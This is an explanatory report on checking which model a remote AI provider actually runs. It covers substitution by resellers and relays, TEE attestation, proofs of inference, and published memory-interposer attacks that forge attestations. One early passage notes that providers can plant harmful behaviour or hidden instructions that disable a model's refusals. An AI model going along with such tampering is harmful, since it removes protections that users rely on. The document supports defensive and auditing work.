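# Verifying AI computation by trusted hardware, cryptographic proof and economic incentives

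## What there is to verify when someone else runs the model

Verifying AI computation means finding out which model a remote machine ran, and on which input, without relying on the word of the machine's owner. This is needed because most people who use large language models do not run the models themselves. A user picks a model by name, pays for it, sends text to a company's servers through a programming interface (API) and receives text back. The user cannot reliably tell from that text which model produced it, and a weaker model will often write something equally plausible.

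The provider, which cryptographers call the prover, runs the model and could cheat. A checker is any party that examines the provider's work, such as the user, an auditor, a competitor or a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). Checkers have three main tools: a chip that signs a statement about the software it loaded, a mathematical proof that the output follows from a fixed model, and penalties that make cheating unprofitable. Following one request through the machine helps show what each tool can catch.

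### From prompt to reply

Meta has published the model Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. According to NVIDIA, it has 400 billion weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training has fixed. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which selects a small part of its weights, about 17 billion, for each token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, which the model handles as a number. Each selected weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a 1,024-token request requires some 35 trillion arithmetic operations.

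The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results, then generates the reply one token at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. The draw also depends on a starting number called the sampling seed, so the same seed and the same probabilities give the same token. A checker who does not know the seed cannot tell from one reply whether an odd word came from an unlikely draw or from a different model.

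Providers can also choose how precisely to store the weights. Maverick's weights fill 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 400 at 8 bits and 200 at 4 bits. Using fewer bits, which is called quantization, saves chips and time, and the loss of quality can be small. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, reports that an 8-bit version matched the 16-bit reference on four benchmarks of coding, mathematics and science. Quantization is therefore not fraudulent in itself, but a provider that advertises 16-bit weights and serves 4-bit weights is not delivering what it advertised.

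### What can go wrong unseen

The most obvious motive for cheating is money, since a provider who bills for a large model but runs a smaller one needs less hardware per token and keeps the difference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, distinguish full substitution, where every request goes to the cheaper model, from mixed routing, where only some do. Mixed routing is harder to detect, especially because a provider who recognises a test question can send it to the genuine model. A provider can also change how a model behaves without switching to a smaller one. Miao and colleagues mention undisclosed further training that plants harmful behaviour in a model, and hidden instructions placed before the user's text that switch off its refusals.

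A dishonest or careless provider may run the requested model but alter its input or output. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) uses the term "silent truncation" for when a service drops part of the conversation or reply because of its own hidden limits, without telling the user. Any intermediary that can read the traffic can also rewrite it, for instance by changing a command that a coding assistant is about to execute. Grace Kind distinguishes four guarantees that a user might want: that the input, the settings and the model are the ones requested, and that the output is the one the model generated.

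That scheme doesn't cover retained data, since a provider can return a perfect answer and still keep a prompt it promised to delete. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported on about two million test prompts that it had sent to AI services over several months. Each contained a unique web address and fake keys to an empty cloud account, so that when someone used a key, Dragos could work out which prompt had leaked. At least three providers showed signs of a leak, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's entry point for one model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some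 of those endpoints lost the label only as a precaution.

### Evidence of substitution

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured model substitution among what they call shadow APIs. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, often in countries where the developers do not sell it, and do not document where they send requests. The researchers started from code published with papers at two 2024 conferences and found 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used. They then tested eight models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints.

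Their main tool was LLMmap, a program that sends an endpoint a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more, it was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually different from the official ones. Two services answered requests for GPT-5 with text resembling that of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model drew answers like those of its non-reasoning model. To calibrate the method, the team set up six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that substituted another. LLMmap was right 96% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 3%. At that rate, false alarms would account for fewer than one of the 11 mismatches.

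The headline figure needs some care because in four of the eleven cases the fingerprint indicated a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would not save money. Careless routing or confusion between closely related models might explain these cases. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports but does not prove the identity of the model behind an endpoint, and that it does not establish intent. Checking a model's identity can also miss a serious problem. The fingerprint for Gemini-2.5-flash matched at all three services, yet accuracy on a set of medical examination questions fell from 83.82% at the official API to about 37%.

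In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 20 relays (intermediaries that forward requests) selling the newer models GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 with the official APIs. They used questions that the genuine models answer correctly and cheaper models tend to miss. They flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged as much or more, but with so few relays this difference is only suggestive (p = 0.07). When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 relay-model pairs had gained or lost a flag. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests, and the team confirmed that one of them billed for the extra tokens.

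Neither study could establish for certain which model had run, and better tests of the text will only partly change that. Honest providers also alter the text by choosing their own temperature, penalising repetition or adding a default instruction, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) presents an audit that allows for such choices. At each of 26 honest endpoints, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. When a provider swapped the model on one request in ten, 200 requests were enough for near-certain detection if the substitute came from another model family, but the detection rate was zero for one deployment of the previous release of the same model.

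Differences in precision are also easier to detect in some models than in others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) perfectly distinguished two precisions of one model from their text, but scored 0.67 on another model, where 0.5 is guessing. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that software-only methods are fundamentally unreliable, which seems too harsh for crude swaps but is fair for subtle ones.

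### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A firmer check needs a fixed reference to compare against. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long. Changing a single bit of the file gives an entirely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice find two files with the same hash. A 32-byte hash can therefore identify Maverick's 800 gigabytes of weights. A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

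A commitment is a short fingerprint of data, often built from hashes, that the provider publishes in advance so that it cannot later change the data unnoticed. The provider can also open a commitment at chosen positions, revealing a few values and proving that they belong to the committed data, without revealing the rest (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

None of this yet verifies the computation. As aneralabs points out in *the unverifiable model trust optimisation*, a published hash of the weights does not prove that the provider used them for a particular request, and a signed reply proves only who signed it. A provider could commit to Maverick, run a model a tenth of the size and sign the result, because nothing links the commitment to the reply.

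### Environment, result and behaviour

Hardware attestation covers the environment where the computation runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner, and an attestation is the chip's signed statement of which software it loaded and in what configuration. A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip of a certain make loaded a program with a certain hash. It is valid even if the program has a bug, so to conclude that a reply came from Maverick, the checker must also know that the program loads the committed weights, runs them as described and signs its replies with a key that stays inside the TEE.

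A cryptographic proof of inference verifies the result, regardless of which machine produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how the provider commits to a model and then proves, for each response, that this model produced it. If the proof passes, the output follows from the committed weights and the given input, except with a very small probability of error. Xia and colleagues make clear that the proof covers only what the engineers encoded. If the engineers left out the random sampling of tokens or the rule for when a reply ends, the provider could pick convenient tokens or stop early, and the proof would still pass.

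Economic incentives influence the provider's behaviour by requiring a deposit, which the provider loses if someone reruns the computation and shows that the result was wrong. A pass here means only that nobody successfully challenged the result in the time allowed. How much confidence that deserves depends on whether anyone was likely to check and whether the provider stood to lose more than it could gain by cheating.

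The routes also differ in whether they prevent the provider from seeing, and so retaining, the user's prompt. A provider normally has to see the prompt to compute a proof. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so it hides the provider's weights from the checker, but it does not hide the prompt from the provider. A deposit does not hide it either. A TEE can keep the prompt from the machine's owner, provided that the program inside does not send it out.

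Passing verification in any of these senses does not show that an answer is true or that a model is safe. If Maverick gives the wrong year for a battle, a valid proof shows only that Maverick produced that answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about data that a program fetches from the web. The technology can establish that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that it rained. Similarly, a provider can commit to a model with a planted backdoor as easily as to any other model.

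### Why honest machines get different numbers

Maverick's weights are public, so a checker with enough hardware could rerun the request and compare the results. But two machines that both run the model correctly, with the same weights, prompt and seed, may produce different numbers.

Computers store most model values in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the total. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a number has eight significant binary digits, so the only whole numbers it can represent between 256 and 512 are even. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because 257 is rounded to 256 at each step, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. Graphics processors (GPUs) usually keep running sums in a wider format, which makes such discrepancies far smaller but does not remove them.

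Each value inside a model is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU splits the sum into pieces, adds them up in parallel and combines the partial totals. How it splits the sum depends on the dimensions of the computation. Providers batch requests from many users so that one pass over the weights serves them all, and the software may split the sums differently for a batch of one than for a batch of 64. The same request to Maverick can therefore yield slightly different scores at quiet and busy times. This usually doesn't change the reply. But when two candidate tokens are almost tied, the small difference can change which one is chosen, and the two replies then diverge because every later token depends on that choice. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small difference can also settle a near tie over which weights process a token.

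A provider can suppress these differences by running the model with a batch size of one and deterministic GPU routines. The API-TAIL audit did this for its own scoring, and repeated runs agreed to the last bit. But a commercial service that handled requests one at a time would leave most of its hardware idle. Without such measures, a checker that demands exact agreement fails honest providers, while one that allows a margin of tolerance may pass a lightly quantized model.

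Attestation avoids the difficulty because it compares software rather than numbers. Proof systems avoid it by converting the model to integers or fixed-point numbers, whose exact arithmetic gives the same sum in any order. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured do this. The proof then holds for the converted model, whose answers can differ slightly from those of the floating-point original.

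## How a chip vouches for the software it runs

A provider that serves Maverick from a rented server normally has to trust the cloud company that owns the machine, and the user has to trust both. Whoever controls the server's operating system can normally read the memory of every program on it and swap one program for another. Hardware that prevents this is called confidential computing. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both create a confidential virtual machine, which is an operating system and its programs, held in memory that the processor encrypts with a key the rest of the server never holds. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have offered a matching mode since the Hopper generation (H100 and H200), but it works only alongside a processor that supports confidential computing.

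A remote user cannot see whether any of this is switched on. Attestation provides the evidence through a chain of signatures that begins in the factory.

### Two chips, two signed reports

When NVIDIA makes a GPU, it burns a secret device identity key into the silicon. NVIDIA has published little about how the GPU uses this key, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's design from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. Its evidence indicates that one small security processor on the GPU has sole access to the key and produces the attestation reports. Each time the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key pair and signs the public key with the identity key. NVIDIA certifies the identity key, so a checker who trusts NVIDIA's root certificate can verify the signatures and confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine chip.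 Intel and AMD use similar certificate chains for their processors.

The server's own software starts the confidential virtual machine, but the user does not have to trust it to load the right one. Before any code inside runs, the processor hashes the machine's initial memory, including the firmware and the core of the operating system. Doctoring the image would change this hash, which is called the measurement. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that Linux can also log hashes of files that the machine opens later. It enters each hash in a protected register, which replaces its value with a hash of the old value and the new entry, so nobody can delete or reorder log entries unnoticed.

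On TDX, the virtual machine next asks the processor for a report, which contains the measurement and a short field that the virtual machine can fill with any data. The processor adds an authentication code, computed with a key that no software can read. The host passes the report to Intel's quoting enclave, a separate protected program on the same server, which checks the authentication code and signs the report to produce what Intel calls a quote. An AMD processor signs its report itself.

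The client sends a random number, and the virtual machine fills the report's free field with a hash of that number and of a public key it has generated. Because the hash includes the random number, the client can tell that the report isn't an old one. The client can then use the public key to encrypt messages that only this virtual machine can read.

The GPU issues its own report, as *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed list of measurements of its firmware and configuration. The checker checks the certificate chain, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware version, and compares them one by one with the GPU's measurements. The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on a shared secret, from which they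 derive the keys for all traffic between them.

A checker needs both the GPU's report, which covers the GPU's firmware and mode, and the processor's report, which is the only one that contains the measurement of the server program. The virtual machine can include the GPU's report in its own quote, or its measured software can reject a GPU that fails the check.

All this evidence depends on a large trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for an attestation to be reliable. It includes both chip makers and their firmware, as well as the whole operating system inside the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues note that most of NVIDIA's part is closed to inspection. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program with a much smaller supporting layer, but in *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found it considerably harder to use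 for complex workloads.

### From the first check to the reply

Before sending a prompt, the client's software checks the signatures and the random number, and compares the measurements with published fingerprints of the software it expects. It encrypts the prompt with the public key from the report only if every check passes.

If the weights are secret, the provider's disks hold only an encrypted copy, and a key service releases the decryption key after checking the attestation reports itself. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes such a service for clusters of servers. The service runs in its own confidential virtual machine, so others can verify its software through attestation too. The design treats the provider's own staff as untrusted, which a user needs in order to check the provider, but it assumes that whoever houses the machine will not physically attack the hardware.

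The prompt now travels encrypted through the provider's network to the virtual machine, which decrypts it and turns it into tokens. To pass data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it again and places it in a buffer outside its protected memory. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it and runs the model. The results return by the same route, and the virtual machine encrypts the reply for the client.

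A large service has many such machines, and the one the client checked may not be the one that answers. In C8s, the client normally attests an entry machine, which forwards the request over encrypted connections that only attested machines can join. A more cautious client can encrypt the prompt directly for a pool of machines. It encrypts the text once under a new key and attaches a copy of that key for each machine. Each copy adds about 64 bytes, so a pool of 100 machines adds about 6.4 kilobytes.

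The check is quick. Schambach and colleagues measured a mean of 1.16 seconds for a TDX virtual machine with an H200, and a client doesn't need to repeat it for every prompt. It would probably take longer in a live service, because in their test the verifier ran on the same server with certificates already cached, and the pre-production hardware forced the team to skip some checks.

### Tying the weights to the report

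The server program reads Maverick's 800 gigabytes of weights from disk after the virtual machine starts, so they are not in the machine's initial memory. If the attestation covers only that program, a server can produce the same valid report whether it loaded Maverick, a 4-bit copy or a model with a backdoor.

One remedy is to include the expected hash of the weights in the measured image. The program hashes the weights as it loads them and stops if the result differs, which ties the launch measurement to a particular model. Confidential Containers, an open-source project that Imamura describes, uses a similar chain for software. The processor's report includes the hash of a policy, the policy lists the hashes of permitted programs, and measured software enforces the policy.

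The other remedy is to keep the server program general and report the hash of whatever it loaded. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that hash in later attestations, which also cover the input, the system prompt and the output.

In both cases the program must hash the copy it will use, inside protected memory. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads the file a second time, the host can swap the file in between. A server could also load the correct 16-bit file and convert it to 4 bits in memory, so the chip or the program must also measure the setting that controls the conversion.

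Systems do the hashing once because it is slow. In *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a machine with an H100 took about 27 seconds to do the hashing for a single proof of inference with Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights take up 15 gigabytes. At that rate, hashing Maverick would take about 24 minutes, though a faster implementation could split the work among processor cores.

A hash taken at startup cannot reveal later changes to the weights. A confidential virtual machine's memory protection is supposed to prevent such changes, but a phone or laptop may keep the weights in ordinary memory. *AttestLLM* (2025) proposes that these devices check the weights at regular intervals while the model runs. For each check, the device copies a few randomly chosen layers into its TEE and looks for a watermark the developer placed in the weights. Suppose tampering has destroyed the watermark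 in one of 32 layers, and each check examines four layers. A single check has a seven in eight chance of missing the change, but the chance that 20 independent checks all miss it is only about 7%.

### Reproducible builds and public logs

A matching hash is useful only to someone who knows what it stands for. Anyone can download Maverick and compute the hash of its weights. With a proprietary model, the user can confirm only that the hash is the one the developer announced, or that it has not changed since yesterday. Imamura likewise says of software in general that a hash identifies a program without showing what the program does.

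For the server program, the usual solution is to publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that the same source compiles to the same program file, bit for bit, on anyone's computer. Ordinary builds often differ, for instance because they insert the date. An auditor can read the source, check it for code that stores prompts or swaps models, compile it and publish the resulting measurement. Others can repeat these steps, so the client does not have to trust the provider to report the correct measurement.

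For companies that keep their source secret, Imamura proposes using TEEs in place of an auditor. A builder program inside a TEE compiles the secret source and certifies that source with a given hash produces a program with a given measurement. An auditing program, also inside a TEE, runs agreed tests on the source and certifies the results for the same hash. The client checks that both certificates cover the same source and build settings, and that the certified measurement matches the one the live server reports. The builder and the auditing program must themselves be open to inspection, or the client has to trust whoever wrote them.

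Imamura's prototype ran a security scanner on a Python script, a much simpler task than auditing a model server. A developer can also abuse the scheme by running many audits and showing only the favourable ones, so the client should decide in advance which tests it requires.

Even with open source, a provider could publish an honest version for everyone to inspect and announce a different fingerprint to one targeted user. A public log of releases, also called a transparency log, makes this hard to hide. The operator can add entries, but cryptographic links between them expose any later change. If clients accept only fingerprints that appear in the log, a special version for one user has to appear there too. The log does not stop a bad release, and someone has to read it to notice one. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention that the attestations could also go into such a log.

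Frequent updates make software harder to verify. In one configuration of C8s, each machine accepts any program whose hash appears on a signed list. The launch measurement then identifies the software that enforces the list, and whoever holds the signing key can add programs to the list. A client that checks the measurement but not the list therefore can't tell which programs the machine will accept.

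### What happens after loading

Even an attestation that covers the weights establishes only what the chips loaded and does not show that each later step was correct. Schambach and colleagues note that administrators of Kubernetes, the software that commonly manages such clusters, can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and read its data without invalidating the launch measurement. Their system gives decryption keys only to an attested application and disables the functions that copy its memory.

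PAL\*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, is designed to attest an operation as well as a starting state. A request names the operation and includes a random number. For inference, the virtual machine hashes the prompt, the model and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), runs the model and hashes the reply. It then puts the operation's name, the random number and the hashes into the free field of the processor's report, together with the GPU's evidence. Anyone who holds the quote and the reply can check that the attested program took this prompt and these weights and returned this reply.

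That links a published hash to a particular answer, but it would not reveal a bug in the inference code. The definition of an inference also omits the temperature and sampling seed, so a checker who wants to verify those settings needs them fixed in the measured program or added to the hashed inputs.

In a session of 50 prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, PAL\*M's extra work raised the running time from 227 to 256 seconds, or 13%. The increase was about 4% for Gemma 3 4B and 7% for Phi-4-Mini. The baseline was an already confidential machine, so these figures exclude the time that confidential computing itself adds.

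PAL\*M can also attest how a model was made. A proof of quantization shows that the attested program made a smaller version from weights with a known hash. For Llama 3.1 8B, producing the proof added about 5% to a 13-minute job. A provider could use such a proof to show that its 4-bit Maverick derives from Meta's release. Fine-tuning and training are harder to attest because the data may not fit into protected memory, and the program reads the records from an untrusted disk in random order. PAL\*M hashes each record with its position as it reads it and multiplies the hashes together, so the reading order does not affect the result. Training the small model GPT-2 this way took about 6% longer.

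*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) covers what happens while a program is executing. It starts from an attack in which oversized input overwrites a return address in the GPU's memory, so that the GPU jumps to code the program should not run at that point. A check at load time cannot catch this because the program file is intact.

Before deployment, WarpGuard maps the permitted jumps in each GPU kernel, a small program that the GPU runs, such as a matrix multiplication. During execution, it records each jump and checks it against the map. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and threads in a group that follow the same path share one record. WarpGuard also logs which kernel the processor launches from each place in the main program, since an attacker could substitute one legitimate kernel for another. When the team reproduced the attack, the hijacked kernel jumped into a function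 that added 10 instead of 1. The function was a legitimate part of the program, but WarpGuard detected the attack because the jump into it was not on the map.

Tracing in this detail slowed eight image-processing models by factors of 15.5 to 120 on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and similar devices. Recording only function calls reduced the slowdown to factors of 1.9 to 6.9. The prototype trusts the operating system and drivers, whereas confidential computing does not trust those of the host. The prototype's checking of processor traces and launch rules is also unfinished. A hijacked kernel might alter the trace before the processor collects it. A permitted path also doesn't guarantee correct arithmetic, since the kernel can follow every rule while using the wrong numbers.

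### What the protection costs

Published measurements of the throughput lost to confidential inference range from almost nothing to more than half. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on a rented H100 and lost between 4.4% and 7.5%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer prompts. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, a closely related chip, and lost 35% to 63%. Neither study isolates the reason for this difference, but a later benchmark suggests that the serving software can account for much of it.

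In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared confidential and ordinary runs on one server with eight B200s, GPUs from the generation after Hopper. They work for Confidential.ai, which develops a confidential computing platform and so has an interest in low overhead figures, but they also report the high ones.

| Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost | Source |
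|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon with TDX, no GPU | Llama 2 7B, batch of 6, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out | 5.5–10.7% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batches and prompt lengths | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, batches of 1 to 64, 128 tokens in and out | 35–63% | Schambach and colleagues |
| One B200, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
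| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, patched software | The same | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, patched software | The same, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |

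Arithmetic on the GPU runs at practically full speed, and the slowdown comes from moving data or commands across a protected boundary. Each time the processor launches a GPU kernel, it sends an encrypted command, which adds about 12 microseconds on a B200. In one common set-up, generating one token for each request in a batch took about 185 launches, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds. For Qwen3.5-9B with eight requests at once, this cut throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Larger batches spread the same delay over more tokens, and software can reduce the delay by recording a sequence of kernels and launching it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 launches, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

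Encrypted transfers between processor and GPU cause a different delay. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the processor is still collecting the last one. In confidential mode the copy blocks the next step and leaves the GPU idle, which explains the loss of 34% to 39% with unmodified software. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which nearly eliminated the loss. Their before-and-after figures come from models of very different sizes, and a fixed delay slows a 72-billion-parameter model proportionally less than an 8-billion-parameter one. But they also report that the patch brought the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 milliseconds back to 5.63, the same as without protection. The volume of data matters mainly when the weights are loading, since encrypted copies reach only about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU.

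On a processor without a GPU, the performance loss comes from encrypted memory and virtualization. Chrapek and colleagues found that TDX's loss grew to between 12% and 24% when the model ran across two processors, partly because the link between the processors also needs encryption.

Even at 4 bits, Maverick's weights take up 200 gigabytes, more than the 183 usable on a B200, so the model has to be split across GPUs that exchange intermediate results for every token. Hopper leaves NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, unprotected, so confidential traffic between H100s has to take the slower route through the host. Blackwell's biggest change is that it encrypts NVLink. Asad and Grunseid measured a resulting loss of 11% to 18% in raw bandwidth and about 10% in the exchanges that models typically use.

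How much of that a user notices depends on how often the GPUs communicate. MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 3% of its performance on eight GPUs but only 1.5% on four, because fewer GPUs took part in each exchange. The exchanges are heaviest while the model processes the prompt, so requests with short replies slow down the most. GPUs communicate more during training than during inference. Training steps took 11% to 13% longer with 16-bit numbers, and 24% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model trained with 8-bit numbers.

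Chrapek and colleagues list encryption of the GPU's own memory as another improvement of Blackwell over the H100, which leaves that memory unencrypted. They had no Blackwell machine to test, and Asad and Grunseid took the protection as given and measured only its overhead. Models that span several servers remain a problem on both generations, because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, and the data has to pass through the CPUs at each end. A newer standard, TDISP, would bring such devices into the protected area and allow direct transfers, but the hardware and drivers in the B200 test did not yet support it.

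## How hardware trust has failed in practice

An attestation is reliable only if the hardware and software behind it are secure, and since autumn 2025 researchers and intruders have bypassed both. Several attacks defeated the chips. In other cases the chips worked as designed, but the protected software had a flaw or the operator's setup of the service left a gap in the protection.

### Attacks on the memory bus

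Someone who can open a server can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot and use it to observe or interfere with the encrypted traffic between the processor and the memory. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* reports that an American and a European team independently published such attacks within days of each other in autumn 2025.

The American attack, WireTap, only records memory traffic. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) explains that this was enough to produce attestations that pass for those of a genuine SGX program. The European attack, Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory addresses. This let the team read and change memory that SGX protects and falsify attestation on AMD machines. Both attacks worked only on older DDR4 memory. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail*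 (2025) confirms that the American team then extended WireTap to the DDR5 memory of newer Xeon processors.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe that extension in *TEE.fail*. It exploits the processor's deterministic encryption, which always gives the same ciphertext for the same data in the same place. An observer can learn to recognise certain ciphertexts and infer which values the processor is using while it computes a signature. The team needed only one signing operation to recover the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys. Intel rated the machine's firmware as fully up to date. With this key, they could use any computer, with no protection running, to sign any TDX or SGX report they liked.

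The GPU's separate report did not prevent the attack. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran a language-model application outside any TEE while passing both checks. A provider with such a key could send clients a valid attestation for Maverick's server program but answer them with a model a tenth of the size. On AMD's newest server processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. This result is narrower because those keys belong to the program, not the chip.

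*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, describes a successor to Battering RAM that works on DDR5. The interposer drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Encryption does not reveal this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the team started their own virtual machine, replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program, and received a validly signed report containing the false measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones only read data.

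The costs below are those that the research teams give for their own attacks, with Keysight's figure for WireTap.

| Attack | Published | Memory | Products affected | Equipment | Result for attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Forged SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Falsified attestation on AMD |
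| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel certifying key extracted, reports forged on any computer |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | Launch measurement forged on TDX |

Money is therefore no longer much of an obstacle. Earlier work had put the cost of a memory interposer at around $170,000, and some companies that relied on TEEs had dismissed such attacks as feasible only in a laboratory. The remaining obstacle is access, because all four attacks require someone at the machine for a short time. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts this at about three minutes for TEE.fail. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's operating system. The machine's owner already has this combination of access, which an outsider would find hard to get.

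### Whoever houses the machine is a trusted party

Neither AMD nor Intel treated the 2025 attacks as defects to fix. AMD announced no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel also excludes physical attacks, and did not change that in its announcement.

The exclusion follows from an engineering decision to give up some memory protection for greater capacity. Intel's original SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption and detected altered and outdated data, but it covered at most 512 megabytes. Servers needed up to a terabyte, so the designers dropped some of these protections. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot restore them on current processors with a microcode update (a patch to the chip's internal instructions), and therefore expect interposers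 to keep working for the foreseeable future.

This may be a reasonable trade for a server in a guarded data centre, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise that confidential computing protects data even from the cloud provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who could get the brief physical access an attack requires: technicians and contractors who work near the racks, someone who tampers with the hardware in transit, and authorities who compel the operator to open the machine. A checker who relies on an attestation therefore also relies on the company that runs the data centre.

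How much that matters depends on whether the party with a motive to cheat also has physical access to the machine. If a provider rents its servers from a large cloud company, it cannot install an interposer itself, and the cloud company would have to take part in the fraud or fail to notice it. If the provider owns the servers and keeps them on its own premises, only its own honesty would prevent it from installing one.

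Some networks let anyone contribute a machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes one, run by Manifold Labs, whose hardware owners are anonymous and unverified. Two of the paper's authors work at Intel. The network releases the key to each virtual machine's disk only after a successful attestation, ties the machine to one internet address and repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes. These measures make it hard to copy the disk to another computer or replay an old report. But an owner who had extracted an attestation key could pass every check by sending forged reports from the right address.

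One weak machine can also expose others. Chuang and colleagues examined Secret Network, a blockchain whose nodes all hold the same master key inside SGX. They extracted one node's key and used it to obtain the master key, which gave them access to the whole network's data. A checker that accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip has a similar problem, because it is only as secure as the least protected of those chips.

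The main response has been to verify where a machine is. Since TEE.fail, according to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain-based services have begun to check that a chip sits in a known cloud company's data centre, or to accept only individual processors on an approved list. These checks block a key stolen from a hobbyist's server, but they don't stop a dishonest employee inside an approved data centre, and users must trust whoever compiles the list.

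Stronger memory protection would help customers who want to keep their data private more than it would help a checker who suspects the provider. Intel responded to Battering RAM by pointing to an encryption feature on some Xeons that gives additional protection, SecurityWeek reported. TDX also has an optional mode with cryptographic integrity checks. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode stops an attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but not from forging the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine. A cheating provider would want to forge that measurement to deceive a checker.

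### Breaking the chip with software alone

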